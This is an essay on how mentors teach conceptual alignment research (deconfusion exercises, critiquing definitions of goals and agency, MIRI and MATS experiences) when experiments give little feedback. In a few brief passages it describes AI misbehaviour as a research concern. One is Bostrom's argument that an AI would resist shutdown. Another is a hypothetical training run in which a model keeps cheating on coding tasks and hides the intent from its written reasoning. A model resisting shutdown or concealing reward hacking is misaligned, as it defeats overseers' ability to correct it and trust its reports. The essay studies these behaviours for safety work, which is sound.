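# Mentoring conceptual and theoretical alignment research without empirical feedback

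## Conceptual alignment research and its missing feedback

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Many alignment researchers train models, measure their behaviour and run experiments. Others do conceptual alignment research, which mainly produces arguments, definitions and problem statements. Theoretical alignment research is the part of this work in which researchers state claims mathematically and try to prove them. Much of it belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals, beliefs and optimisation are.

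Newcomers usually learn research from someone who already does it, either during a doctorate or in a short programme such as MATS (formerly SERI MATS), which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors for about ten to twelve weeks. In experimental work, students also get empirical feedback, because an experiment can show that they are wrong whatever their mentor thinks. Conceptual work provides little of this feedback, so beginners often cannot tell whether their arguments are any good without asking someone.

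### What the work produces

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom set out a well-known argument that a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to stop its operators from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. The reason is that the goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running.

One example of a definition is the 2022 proposal by Zachary Kenton and colleagues that an agent is a system that would change how it acts if its actions affected the world differently. A commuter who would take another road if the bridge closed is an agent under this definition, but a falling rock is not.

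Two programs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each can read the other's code. Each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Both programs end up cooperating, although this looks circular because each program's choice depends on the other's. Let C be the statement "both programs cooperate". If C is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both will cooperate. The proof system can therefore prove "if C is provable, then C". By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, a system that can prove this can also prove C, so the programs cooperate. Andrew Critch extended the result in 2019 to programs that can search only for a limited time.

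Anyone who knows the logic can check that proof, but it gives no evidence about whether advanced AI systems will ever read one another's code and reason in this way.

### Why do it at all?

Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) gives a practitioner's reason for working without empirical feedback. The systems that worry Altair do not exist yet, and building one to study it would be too dangerous. In Altair's view, current models do not show the phenomenon in question, and researchers already know the underlying laws (the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms) but do not understand what follows from them. Altair's favourite precedent is computer science, where people worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had a quantum computer. The essay also presents Alan Turing's work on computability as an effort to build better machines. Two readers objected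 that Turing had been answering a question in pure mathematics, and Altair conceded being unsure. If the readers are right, Turing's work is still an example of theory preceding the machine, but it is a weaker precedent for developing theory with a practical goal in mind.

Rice and Manheim (2022) give the fullest account of the dispute in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*. "Highly reliable agent designs" is a research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that studies where standard formal models of agents break down. Rice and Manheim identify four cases for it. The most modest is that the work produces useful results along the way, such as a better idea of how a flawed decision procedure could make an AI system fail. The other three hold that alignment is hopeless without it. The deconfusion case is that people are still too confused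 about agency to know what problem they are solving, like engineers aiming a rocket at the Moon before calculus was invented. (Deconfusion means making a topic clear enough to think about without talking nonsense.) The precise specification case requires a theory exact enough that someone could build an advanced system from it and understand the result. The prediction case requires a theory that can roughly predict what any agent will do, including an opaque neural network. Precise specification therefore requires that we can understand and predict at least one system satisfactorily, while prediction requires this for every system.

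Most objections are to the ambitious versions of this research. Rohin Shah expects MIRI's theories to stay too imprecise to support further layers of theory. Paul Christiano suspects that good reasoning is simply messy. Daniel Dewey pointed out that the nearest existing examples, mathematical models of ideal reasoning such as AIXI, do not seem to have been applicable to real systems. The usual objection to deconfusion is that experimental safety work clears up confusion too.

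Proponents have sometimes used more than one of these cases, or left it unclear which they meant. This is a problem for mentors, because a student who does not know which case the mentor holds cannot know what success would look like. For example, a theorem about an ideal reasoner that nobody could build may count as progress in deconfusion but be worthless for prediction. Deconfusion does not require a finished theory, which makes it the easiest of the three strong cases to defend but also the least helpful to a student deciding whether this week's work was any good.

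### Two weekly meetings

Imagine two students with the same mentor and an hour a week each.

The first trains language models. She hypothesises that a model will stop cheating on coding tasks if training penalises it whenever its written reasoning mentions an intention to cheat. She starts the run on Monday, and by Wednesday the reasoning no longer mentions cheating, but the model cheats about as much as before. (Bowen Baker and colleagues reported a real result much like this in 2025.) She knows before the meeting that she was wrong, and if her mentor liked the hypothesis, the mentor has to give it up too. In the meeting, the mentor asks whether her test for cheating is sound and suggests a comparison run without the penalty. She can settle both by Friday. The mentor also tells her which follow-up deserves the next fortnight, and she has to take that advice on trust, at least until the next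 result comes in.

The second student is trying to define "goal". He brings his mentor a half-page proposal that a system has a goal if it reaches the same end state from many different starting states. After thinking for a minute, the mentor offers a marble in a bowl as a counterexample. The marble ends at the bottom wherever it is dropped, but nobody wants to say it has a goal. The student accepts this at once, and with more practice he could have found the counterexample himself.

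So the student adds a requirement that the system must also change course when something blocks its way. The mentor then brings up an ant colony. *A phylogeny of agents* describes how an economist, a biologist and a cognitive scientist can watch the same ants and each see a different kind of agent, all with good evidence. Under the amended definition, both the colony and each ant seem to have the goal, and the student doesn't know whether that is a defect.

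The mentor then raises a more serious objection, that the definition assumes a mind's goal can be separated from the rest of it. In a passage that a reader quoted against Altair, Nate Soares expects the first minds people build to be a mess of interconnected kludges with no such separate part. If Soares is right, no amount of patching will make the definition useful for those systems. The student can defend the definition, patch it again or drop it, but he can't observe anything before next week that would show him which to do.

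The student needs the mentor's view on whether the ant colony matters, what the definition is for, and who has tried this before and where they got stuck. Nobody else there can give him that, and if the mentor is wrong about any of it, he has no training run to use as counterevidence. The field will not correct them soon either, and a student in a short programme has only about ten weeks. When the essay appeared, Altair had been doing this research for a little over three years, did not yet have a theory that made strong claims, and thought it could quite possibly take a few more years.

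The two students' situations differ in degree. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may differ, and finds plenty of fuzzy tasks in experimental alignment work. The first student's run concerned one model, so someone has to judge what it implies for a far more capable model, and nobody can safely check that judgment by deploying such a model and waiting to see. She depends on her mentor for that judgment, while the second student depends on his mentor for nearly everything after the marble.

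### Where the information comes from

In *MATS Models*, John Wentworth (2022) describes the methods he tried on MATS participants that summer. He treats research as a search through an enormous space of possible theories. Only a tiny fraction are true or useful, so a researcher needs a great deal of information to narrow them down. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Finding the one good theory among a million candidates takes at least log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits.

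Experiments are a rich source of feedback, though Wentworth thinks people often design them badly. A test that only confirms or refutes a hypothesis yields at most one bit of information. He prefers experiments that offer a way of looking at a system, such as computing the largest singular values of a matrix taken from a neural network. These can show whether information passes through a narrow bottleneck, and may also reveal things nobody thought to ask about. Experiment without theory also works poorly, because the world has too many dimensions to explore blindly. He therefore put a theorist and an experimentalist on the same team.

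One source for the second student's 20 bits is what he already knows. In Wentworth's "existing evidence" exercise, students take a claim and ask what they would already expect to see in the world if it were true. Altair relies on the same source, and counts decades of living and long conversations with other researchers as enough real-world information about agents. Several readers disagreed. One wrote that a theorist who cannot see how experiments would be relevant has no way to discover that a theory is wrong for the question. Another, Nate Showell, complained that the field uses humans and present AI systems mainly as targets to overfit its models to. Altair answered that doing without experiments is not the same as avoiding all contact with reality, that he constantly worries whether his assumptions match the world, and that the aim is a theory with testable predictions. This is a fair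 answer for Altair, but it is less helpful to a beginner, who does not yet have the judgment to check his assumptions this way.

Mathematics is another source of feedback. A proof adds no information in the information-theoretic sense, because its conclusion already followed from the premises. But people don't have time to work out everything their premises imply, so a proof can still rule out candidate ideas, regardless of anyone's opinion of them.

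The rest has to come from other people, which for a student mostly means the mentor. If a mentor rejects 99 ideas in 100, a verdict without a reason gives the student only about 0.08 bits of information on average, because the student could have guessed it. A rejection with a reason can rule out every idea that shares the fault. But Wentworth also has reasons for wanting a listener to hold back while an idea is still vague. He credits Soares with the claim that turning a vague intuition into mathematics involves at most two people, one of whom only helps the other get the idea out. The helper asks for examples and repeats back what they have understood, but doesn't suggest solutions or ways the idea might fail, because a half-formed idea is easy to destroy and replace with someone else's. The second student's mentor did the opposite within a minute. Mentors have to both criticize ideas and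 help students express them, often in the same hour, and doing one can interfere with the other.

### When an intuition deserves trust

If so much depends on a mentor's sense of what is promising, it matters how people develop that sense. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) addresses the general question. Daniel Kahneman had made his name by exposing flawed intuitions, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions work, but they largely agreed on two conditions for intuitive expertise. The environment must be regular, with stable relations between noticeable cues and what happens afterwards. People must also have had the chance to learn those relations through long practice, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can detect a dangerous infection before the blood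 test does. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition, and Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

An expert's confidence is no guide to whether they are right. It tends to depend on how coherent the evidence is, and weak evidence can be very coherent. This finding is uncomfortable for conceptual alignment research, which largely produces coherent stories.

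Conceptual alignment research meets the conditions for some kinds of judgment but not others. Kahneman and Klein list mathematicians among the professions with real expertise, and a mentor who has seen hundreds of attempted proofs and definitions fail, usually within the hour, has had the right practice to spot the next failure. Judging whether a line of work will help align systems that do not yet exist is much more like political forecasting, because no mentor has seen how even one such case turned out. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. They add that experts and onlookers alike find it hard to see where the real skill stops. A student who has watched a mentor refute three definitions in a row will naturally trust the mentor's opinion of a research agenda too, despite having little reason to do so.

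Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by hand without washing between patients, and so gave them the disease. A mentor who tells students that an idea is a dead end, and then sees that nobody makes progress on it, risks the same mistake, because the warning may have discouraged them from trying.

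Kahneman and Klein did not study alignment mentors, so none of this is direct evidence about them. It does suggest giving more weight to a mentor's judgement that a step fails than to their judgement that a direction is promising. Programmes that choose mentees after a short acquaintance face a similar difficulty.

### What evaluation is still possible

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) asks whether people could check alignment research that AI systems produce, and concludes that the conceptual part would be the hardest to check. He defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate it, regardless of how much thought went into it. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because others could test it by prediction and by mathematics. Where neither method is available, people think and argue about the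 work without reaching an answer. Carlsmith writes that humanity has a weak record at this, and points to the persistent disagreements in philosophy, politics and futurism. Opinion was similarly unsettled among Altair's readers. One of them quoted Richard Ngo as a critic of treating intelligence like physics, and Ngo then joined in to say that he had since changed his position dramatically and now held something close to the view he used to criticise.

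A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. That is true, but an ordinary scientist's new concept is soon tested against data, while the second student's definition of "goal" may go untested for years.

Theoretical work has the same problem, even though people are good at checking proofs. A referee can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but that doesn't show they are the right definitions. Carlsmith is therefore right to include several mathematical papers in his list of conceptual research, among them the 2016 work of Scott Garrabrant and colleagues on how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. In his essay *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis gives an example from pure mathematics, a theorem of his own that he knew to be true as soon as he conceived of it.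 The proof was straightforward, and the hard part had been sensing that something of the kind should exist and finding the concepts to express it.

Some evaluation is still possible without empirical feedback. Carlsmith observes that analytic philosophers agree on few of the big answers but agree reasonably well on what counts as good work, such as a new argument or a forceful objection. A student can therefore learn whether an objection is strong long before anyone knows whether the thesis is true. Carlsmith also proposes testing methods of supervising AI systems on problems with known answers, for example by planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and seeing whether people can find them with help. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an AI system the notes and intermediate documents of a finished research project and seeing how well it continues the work. Either test would work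 on a student, with some preparation by the mentor, and would provide a mark that does not depend on the mentor's opinion, which is rare in this kind of work. However, the tests cover only questions that somebody has already settled, which excludes the student's own.

For open questions, mentors rely on substitutes for experiments. They set deconfusion exercises, criticise definitions, ask for proofs, look for counterexamples and ask students to look for the obstacle that most proposed solutions fail to overcome. They also have students argue in writing with someone who disagrees and, where possible, derive predictions about real AI systems.

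## Practising deconfusion

The student who was trying to define "goal" could accept every counterexample to his definition and still have no better one to offer, because he had no clear idea of what he meant by the word. Researchers at and around MIRI use "deconfusion" to mean the work of forming such an idea, and a few have tried to teach it through exercises.

### What counts as deconfusion

The term comes from Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, whose *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (Soares, 2018) defines deconfusion roughly as making people able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. At ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty Soares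 was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others worked out after 1700. Two infinite collections have the same size if one can pair off their members. Adding eight names to the head of an endless list therefore leaves its size unchanged, since the old first name moves to ninth place, the old second name to tenth, and so on. But taking one endless list out of another can leave nothing, eight names, or endlessly many, so "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer and the step to 8 = 0 fails.

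Soares concluded that deconfusion can pass from one person to another, since he did not have to be as good a mathematician as Cantor to benefit from Cantor's work. This helps mentors only with what somebody has already worked out. A student can learn Cantor's concepts from a textbook, but in conceptual alignment research the student has to work out new ones. Soares was confused himself, and wrote that if pressed on what he meant by "optimization", he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense. He also suspected that some alignment problems arise only when an AI system reasons about the real world, which the Go-playing program AlphaGo does not do because it considers only a board. Yet a hunter-gatherer who believes that spirits fill the forest has a badly wrong picture of the world and still seems to be reasoning about it, and Soares could not say how this differs from what AlphaGo does.

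Soares remarks that the result of deconfusion usually sounds obvious once someone has stated it, so a student who has made real progress may come to a meeting with a sentence that everyone there thinks they already knew. He also apologises that his own papers do a poor job of saying what he had been confused about before. A note from the previous month, in which the student tried and failed to explain the same thing, would be better evidence of progress than the sentence itself.

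Soares's definition describes a result, but a student also needs to know how to reach it. In June 2021, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi tried to describe the process in an essay collected on the *Deconfusion* page of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this research appears. His doctoral thesis on distributed computing had mostly worked out how an existing abstract formalism related to the models that other researchers used, rather than offering new algorithms or impossibility proofs. Neither his reviewers nor his supervisors quite knew what to do with it. He later decided that he had been doing deconfusion.

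In Shimi's account, a researcher resolves a confusion by reducing the confusing idea to better understood ones, with an application in mind. The application can be as slight as satisfying curiosity, but the researcher looks for the version of the idea that helps with it, never for the idea's essence. Someone who wants to predict what a neural network will do in a new situation may need a different definition of "goal" from someone who wants to decide whether an AI system deserves blame.

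People often have only a nagging sense that they are confused, so Shimi lists signs. They say one thing about a topic and later the opposite. They have too many intuitions about it to find what those intuitions have in common, or their intuitions cover only a small fraction of the cases. They change what a word means between two steps of an argument, which is easy to miss when they are arguing with themselves. They disagree with a colleague, and the two never identify the claim that causes the disagreement. The available words seem to draw distinctions in the wrong places. Not knowing what is in a textbook does not count as confusion, because reading the textbook would fix it.

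Shimi calls the main product of deconfusion a handle, an explanation of the confusing idea in terms of clearer ones. A formal definition is the most exact kind of handle, but a list of representative examples or a story about how an AI system might fail can also be one. A researcher who repeatedly lacks the concepts needed to build a handle has to create a set of new ones first, which Shimi calls a language. One of his examples is *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that divided the alignment problem into parts in a new way. The third product is a translation, which links the confusing idea to a better-understood field. It can be anything from a loose analogy to an exact mathematical correspondence.

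Shimi thinks people can check deconfusion work, and that it is easier to show wrong than most formal foundational research. A handle should fit the intuitions that prompted it and help with the application. A language passes if researchers can build the handles they wanted it for, and translations face the same tests as handles. These checks are useful because a written definition stays fixed while people argue about it. But the test of fit relies on the same intuitions that were confused to begin with, and the test of usefulness can take many years if the application is to align a system that nobody has built. Shimi applied the test of usefulness to his own analysis and, after a conversation with Soares, agreed that it had not yet passed because it had not made deconfusion any easier.

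### The exercises

Wentworth's exercises in *MATS Models* break this work into habits that a student can practise in an hour, usually with a partner.

The basic habit is to keep a concrete case in mind, which Wentworth calls a prototypical example. The student reads the abstract of a technical paper in an unfamiliar field, stopping after each sentence to sketch something specific it could be about and guessing at unknown words without looking them up. A partner complains that the example is too vague. In a harder version, one person explains an argument and the other keeps demanding examples. Wentworth quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who kept an example in mind when he listened to mathematicians. As they listed the conditions of a theorem, Feynman imagined balls that changed colour and grew hair to meet each condition, and he called the theorem false if it didn't hold for the balls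 he had imagined.

One group of students started with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that any continuous map from a disc to itself leaves at least one point where it was. A student can picture the disc turning, which leaves the centre in place, or shrinking towards a point on its rim, which leaves that point in place. After two or three such cases the student knows what the theorem claims, even without following the proof. The usual problem is that the partner is too polite. Wentworth reports that "approximately 100% of people" complain too little, and tells them to overdo it.

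In the framing exercise, the student starts with a concept and looks for cases. The standard prompt is to find three examples of stable equilibrium unlike any the student has thought of before, and to ask what each looks like through that concept. One example is supermarket queues, which even out because shoppers leave long queues for short ones. Viewing them as an equilibrium leads the student to ask how large a disturbance the queues can absorb before they stop evening out, which few shoppers ask. Wentworth's reasons for the exercise are that people often know a mathematical idea but fail to notice where it applies, and that searching for odd cases shows which parts of the idea are essential. In a later version, students worked in pairs for ten minutes on each concept, and the partner made only small requests, such as asking for a more concrete example. One participant found that some concepts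 suited the exercise much better than others.

Students do the giant text file exercise alone. They write down everything they can think of about a broad topic, such as what natural selection and gradient descent (the usual method of training neural networks, by many small adjustments) tend to produce. They include guesses, half-remembered observations and notes on where an idea came from. Speed matters more than being right, since the file only supplies material for other exercises. Wentworth, who adapted the exercise from one of Soares's, warns students against trying to connect every line to solving the alignment problem.

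Idea extraction needs the most skill from the partner, who acts as the facilitator Soares described. Wentworth explains the role in *How to Play a Support Role in Research Conversations*. The facilitator tries to copy the picture in the other person's head. A vague picture cannot be copied, so the other person has to fill in the details. It helps to ask for two or three examples that differ as much as possible, and for an anti-example, a case the idea should not cover.

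The most tempting mistake for a well-read facilitator is to say that the speaker's idea is just like some known theorem. The conversation then moves to the theorem, because a finished theorem is much easier to talk about than a half-formed thought. Wentworth resists this because the speaker expected the original idea to apply to certain cases, and that expectation may not carry over to the theorem. The facilitator should note the theorem and bring it up later. The rule against steering is flexible. If the speaker has a firm enough grasp of the idea to answer "no, that's not quite right", a wrong suggestion can be useful, since the two can then work out where it goes wrong.

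Readers of the essay found the role harder than it sounds. One enjoyed building on other people's thoughts so much that they found it hard to hold back, and they began asking questions that missed the core of the problem. Another pointed out that both people should agree beforehand on the kind of conversation they are having, or the speaker may be disappointed to get no ideas back. Such an agreement would also help a mentor who has to be both critic and facilitator in the same hour.

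A mentor has to choose among these exercises because students err in opposite directions. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Wentworth describes people who stay abstract and never commit to anything definite, and others who settle on an arbitrary definition too early. Students who stay abstract need someone who keeps asking for examples, while those who define things too early probably need the text file and a patient facilitator.

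### Three rounds on "optimisation"

Suppose a student wants to define optimisation because she hopes to tell whether a trained neural network has learned to search for something on its own. Her partner can ask for examples, object to them and repeat back what she said, but cannot propose a definition.

She begins by saying that optimisation means making things better. Her partner asks for an example, and she offers a company that optimises its deliveries. The partner says that this is impossible to picture, so she describes one driver delivering parcels to five houses, who starts at the depot and goes straight home from the last house. The driver can visit the houses in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, works out the length of each route and takes the shortest. She has now replaced "better" with "fewer kilometres", and can say more exactly that to optimise is to compare the options and pick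 the one that scores best on some measure.

The partner asks for another example, as unlike the driver as possible. She says that evolution optimises animals. The partner asks which animals, and what happens to them. She chooses moths that rest on soot-blackened trees. Birds spot and eat more of the pale ones, so the next generation is darker, and eventually most of the moths match the bark. But no one compared options or picked one, so that part of her definition described drivers, not optimisation in general. She removes it and now defines optimisation as any process whose results score better on some measure than they would by chance.

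Then the partner asks for an example of something that is not optimisation, and she suggests a rock in a field. The partner repeats her definition and asks which measure she would apply to the rock. (This is close to steering, and a stricter facilitator might only have asked why the rock doesn't fit.) She looks for a measure on which the rock does badly, and notices that she could just as easily choose one on which it does perfectly, closeness to the spot where it is lying. Everything optimises under her definition, so she adds a condition that one must fix the measure before looking at the result.

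This condition lets her measure the driver's achievement. If only one of the 120 routes is the shortest, picking it counts as log₂(120), or about 6.9, bits of optimisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, proposed measuring optimisation in roughly this way in 2008.

Her definition is unfinished, because the number depends on what would have happened by chance and she has not said what that means for moths. She also wanted to find out what a network is searching for, but the definition requires her to name the measure first, so it fails Shimi's test of usefulness. Still, she can now say what is missing, which she could not do an hour ago.

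### One apprentice

Wentworth first tried several of these exercises on a single person, following a plan he described in *The Apprentice Experiment* (2021). He believed that experts often cannot explain the skills that matter most because they do not notice them, so students must learn them by watching, trying and being corrected, ideally every day. He also thought that training would work better than selection for jobs that need many skills. If one person in ten has each of five unrelated skills, only one in 100,000 has all five, whereas teaching time should grow only in proportion to the number of skills.

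The apprentice, Aysajan, taught at a Canadian business school and had a doctorate in operations research. Wentworth had planned to choose almost at random from a list of applicants, because a brilliant apprentice's results would have shown little about the training. But Aysajan posted a request for a mentor on LessWrong, and Wentworth took him on after checking his basic technical skills and whether they got along. Wentworth admitted that anyone bold enough to post such a request might not be typical.

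They avoided alignment, which Wentworth considered too hard to practise on. Aysajan began by looking for systems other than probability theory that satisfy the assumptions of Cox's theorem, a standard argument for using probabilities to represent degrees of belief. He read through Wikipedia's lists of unsolved problems and a university's course catalogue to pick ten to twenty hard problems to work on. Wentworth set no measures of success, and expected it to be quite obvious if the experiment went as well as he hoped.

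When a reader asked in 2022 how the mentoring of Aysajan had gone, Wentworth answered that the cycle of practice on hard problems had never properly got going. He had given Aysajan a lot of freedom in what to work on, and now thought he should have assigned the problems, especially early on, and let Aysajan choose later. He had also taught in the wrong order, covering a good deal of technical material before he noticed that Aysajan lacked the habit of working with prototypical examples. Wentworth came to think that this habit greatly increases what people get out of technical study and should have come first. He had also become convinced that about three people working full time in one room get much more done with the same amount of his attention.

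Wentworth trained one apprentice and took no measurements, so the account cannot show that the training worked. Its list of mistakes is more believable than a success story would have been, because Wentworth had reason to want a better result and was close enough to see what went wrong.

### Six weeks of workshops

He had more students at MATS. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, by a participant, Rohan, describes the late 2022 workshops day by day. The group met online four days a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour.

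| Week | Theme | Main exercises | What Rohan reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introductions | Finding disagreements; a "game tree" of proposals and their flaws; planning programs for an infinitely fast computer; predicting where a ball will land | Had few alignment opinions to disagree about; could not get started on the computer exercise |
| 2 | Experiments | Measuring a small image classifier; working out how published experiments might mislead | Found the measurements difficult and did not get far |
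| 3 | Writing | Prototypical examples; explaining a mathematical topic just out of reach | Was excited by the topic exercise but did not finish the write-up |
| 4 | Theory | Defining an agent's "boundary"; framing; stating and proving a conjecture | Enjoyed the definitions but found no suitable conjecture |
| 5 | Strategy | A second game tree; evidence already in the world; inventing measuring tools; the giant text file | Thought the text file excellent and too short at an hour; got little from inventing tools |
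| 6 | Plans | Questions about the field's most important problems; Wentworth's comments on each plan | Found the questions very useful but could not make a good plan |

Rohan was positive overall, and said the exercises had given practice in some research skills and ideas for developing them further. But several exercises depended on participants already being able to list alignment proposals from memory or compute with large matrices. The ball exercise was unusual because everyone could see the answer. Wentworth had a toy track on a table and a metal ball to roll down it. Students asked him for the measurements they needed, worked out where the ball would land and told him where to put the cup, and he then tested their answer.

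Wentworth replied that many of the exercises had probably needed more time and attention than he gave them, and that he had run the conjecture workshop badly. Different exercises helped different people, and he thought a student could not tell from the descriptions which ones would be valuable. Another participant remembered that the group had struggled with the same exercises as Rohan.

Reports like these show what people enjoyed and where they got stuck. Wentworth wrote in *MATS Models* that participants said they got a lot from doing the workshops even once, but that he had no idea how often to repeat them or whether the skills last. He also thought it would take more like a year to produce researchers with his own range of skills. Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison, for example between students who did the exercises and similar students who spent the same 24 or so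 hours reading mathematics.

### A year at MIRI

Another group did get about a year with Soares, who coined the term. From September 2022 he loosely mentored a small team at MIRI that was trying to find out how an advanced AI system's abilities might outrun its alignment, and later to understand idealised forms of goal-directed thinking. *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is a frank discussion of how it went, which other members of the team joined.

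Thomas Kwa describes the method Soares taught. The researcher looks for two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and another that it is impossible, then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the conflict goes away. One practice problem was free will. Asher drives past a cliff on the way to work and does not swerve. Asher feels that swerving was possible, but in a deterministic universe it was not. Kwa saw only an unclear use of the word "could" here, and suspected that the problem excites only people in a certain frame of mind. By the end, he felt much more competent at working on a pair of intuitions once he had one, but he still did not understand how Soares found fruitful pairs.

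Jeremy Gillen, who joined in 2023, describes a case where the work went well. Gillen wanted a simple model of an agent that could learn about the world without changing what its goal meant, and built one around a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts bear on which others. A teammate noticed that the agent could not plan to gather evidence. To fix this, Gillen had to let the agent predict its own future planning, which raised the old problem of how an agent can trust the decisions of a later self it cannot fully predict. Others already had this insight, but reaching it gave Gillen much more respect for earlier work on the problem. The hard part was building an example small enough to work through on paper. Such an example mattered because flaws looked minor and easy to patch until Gillen tried to patch them in it.

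The members disagreed about the year. Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" by the team's output, though he had learned to think more concretely about cognition, the main skill Soares wanted to teach. Gillen had learned more in six months than in any other part of life, but agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Peter Barnett's view fell between theirs. He thought the team had often lost months on directions Soares did not consider promising, and had understood what Soares wanted only around June 2023, when it was too late.

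The arrangement was poor for feedback. Soares met the team for about four hours a day, one week in every six, and withheld many of his detailed ideas because he feared they would help people build more powerful AI. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week. Soares replied that he had not offered to be a mentor. He said that a team member had asked him, and that he had been willing to give money but reluctant to give much attention, so they settled for the arrangement Kwa describes. Gillen found Soares's help extremely valuable in the last few months, when he looked at the team's research and pointed out where it was going wrong. The year is therefore better evidence about the effects of scarce mentoring than about whether deconfusion can be taught.

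Kwa came away doubting that the early stage of deconfusion deserves much investment, partly because he thought biologists had learned more from data than from theory. One reader of *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* strongly defended the investment and changed Kwa's mind about one of his historical examples, the claim that better astronomical data would have made relativity easy to discover.

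### Puzzles with known answers

Kwa also complained that the practice problems were too hard. He thought someone learning a skill should succeed at least half the time, and the team succeeded far less often. They dropped one direction after another as hopeless or irrelevant and learned very little from it.

Raemon, who had been interviewing him, was already looking for practice with better feedback, and described what he found in *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* (2024). Raemon worked through physics puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics* and levels of *Baba Is You*, a video game in which the player rearranges the rules. At first he would work until he felt fairly sure and could think of nothing more to do, then look up the answer and usually find he was wrong. Eventually he built such a clear model of one problem that any answer but his own would have surprised him.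 He still made mistakes after that, but he could tell when part of his understanding was vague. He advises writing down, before checking the answer, either a probability of being right or a sentence such as "this seems probably right but I feel some niggling doubts".

Practising on physics puzzles fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions because the answer comes quickly and is not open to argument. A mentor could use the puzzles to find out whether a student can tell when they have resolved a confusion and when they are just tired of the question. It is uncertain whether this skill carries over to research, because a physics puzzle is properly stated and has an answer, and a question like "what is a goal?" may not be properly stated or have an answer.

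Accounts of such training from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The 2025 essays that LessWrong lists under deconfusion cover particular topics, such as evolution and the control of AI systems, and none of their titles suggests a report on teaching. The nearest thing is *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, from November 2025, which calls itself quickly written and better than nothing. It warns readers that the work is very hard and doesn't especially recommend that they attempt it.

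### One skill or many?

Wentworth's training rests on his claim in *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand* that people can specialise in poorly understood problems across fields. Well-understood problems, such as building a bridge, call for specialised techniques. He argues that if existing techniques were enough for cancer or fusion power, those problems would be well understood too. Working on them therefore takes general skills, such as noticing patterns, finding bottlenecks and building models.

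A commenter on *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand* objected that the post overlooks the skill of formulating a problem. Finding an algorithm is a well-defined task, but the pioneers of computer science had to ask what an algorithm is, and the commenter suspected that far fewer general techniques help with such questions. Wentworth gave the example of P versus NP in reply, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. This problem is stated exactly, but he thought the simpler versions researchers had proposed kept everything that made it hard. Simplifying the hard part would require a new way of dividing up the problem, which is also conceptual work. He recommended trying examples, seeing where proofs fail, and borrowing intuitions from similar real-world systems.

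This is a good answer to the claim that formulating problems is a separate skill, but it is weaker evidence that the skill transfers between subjects. Gillen wished for a bigger library of toy models, which would have been about agents. Rohan's group got stuck on linear algebra. Wentworth later recorded lectures on it, and he names technical content as one of the two main things missing from his short programme. A facilitator can ask anyone the same questions about any subject, but the person answering needs to know a range of cases, including ones like the moths as well as the delivery drivers.

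Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, tried to separate psychologists' expertise in one research area from general expertise at designing and interpreting experiments. A similar study of deconfusion could give the same muddled concept to alignment researchers, people who had only done the exercises, and experienced researchers from a distant field, and have judges rate the results blind. Until someone runs one, a mentor who wants a student to think clearly about agents would do well to set exercises about agents.

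## Criticising proposed definitions of agency, goals and corrigibility

After a good hour with a facilitator, a student has a definition on paper, and the mentor can start criticising it. The mentor can find most faults in a definition by asking five questions. The student who was trying to define "goal" first proposed that a system has a goal if it reaches the same end state from many different starting states, and each question reveals a problem with that definition.

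- What is the definition for? If he wants to predict what a trained network will do somewhere new, a list of the end states it has reached so far won't help much.
- What kind of object does it define? The sentence seems to describe a property of a system, but nobody can check it without a set of starting states, which he has not supplied.
- Which cases does it wrongly include or leave out? It includes the marble in the bowl. It leaves out a mountaineer who wants to reach the summit and usually fails.
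- Which choices does it leave open that the idea does not? (Wentworth calls these degrees of freedom.) Nearly everything in a room ends up "somewhere in the room", while no object ends up with all its atoms in the same places twice. The student can therefore get almost any verdict he likes by describing the end state more or less finely.
- Does it survive when something optimises for it? Suppose a developer trains a network to have as few goals as possible in this sense. The network can bring about the same result every time and vary some irrelevant detail, so that no two end states match.

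The question about optimisation is especially important in alignment because people may one day train AI systems to satisfy the definition. Ordinary words remain useful despite odd exceptions because nobody is looking for those exceptions. But training searches for anything that satisfies the definition, so it can find an exception as easily as what the author meant.

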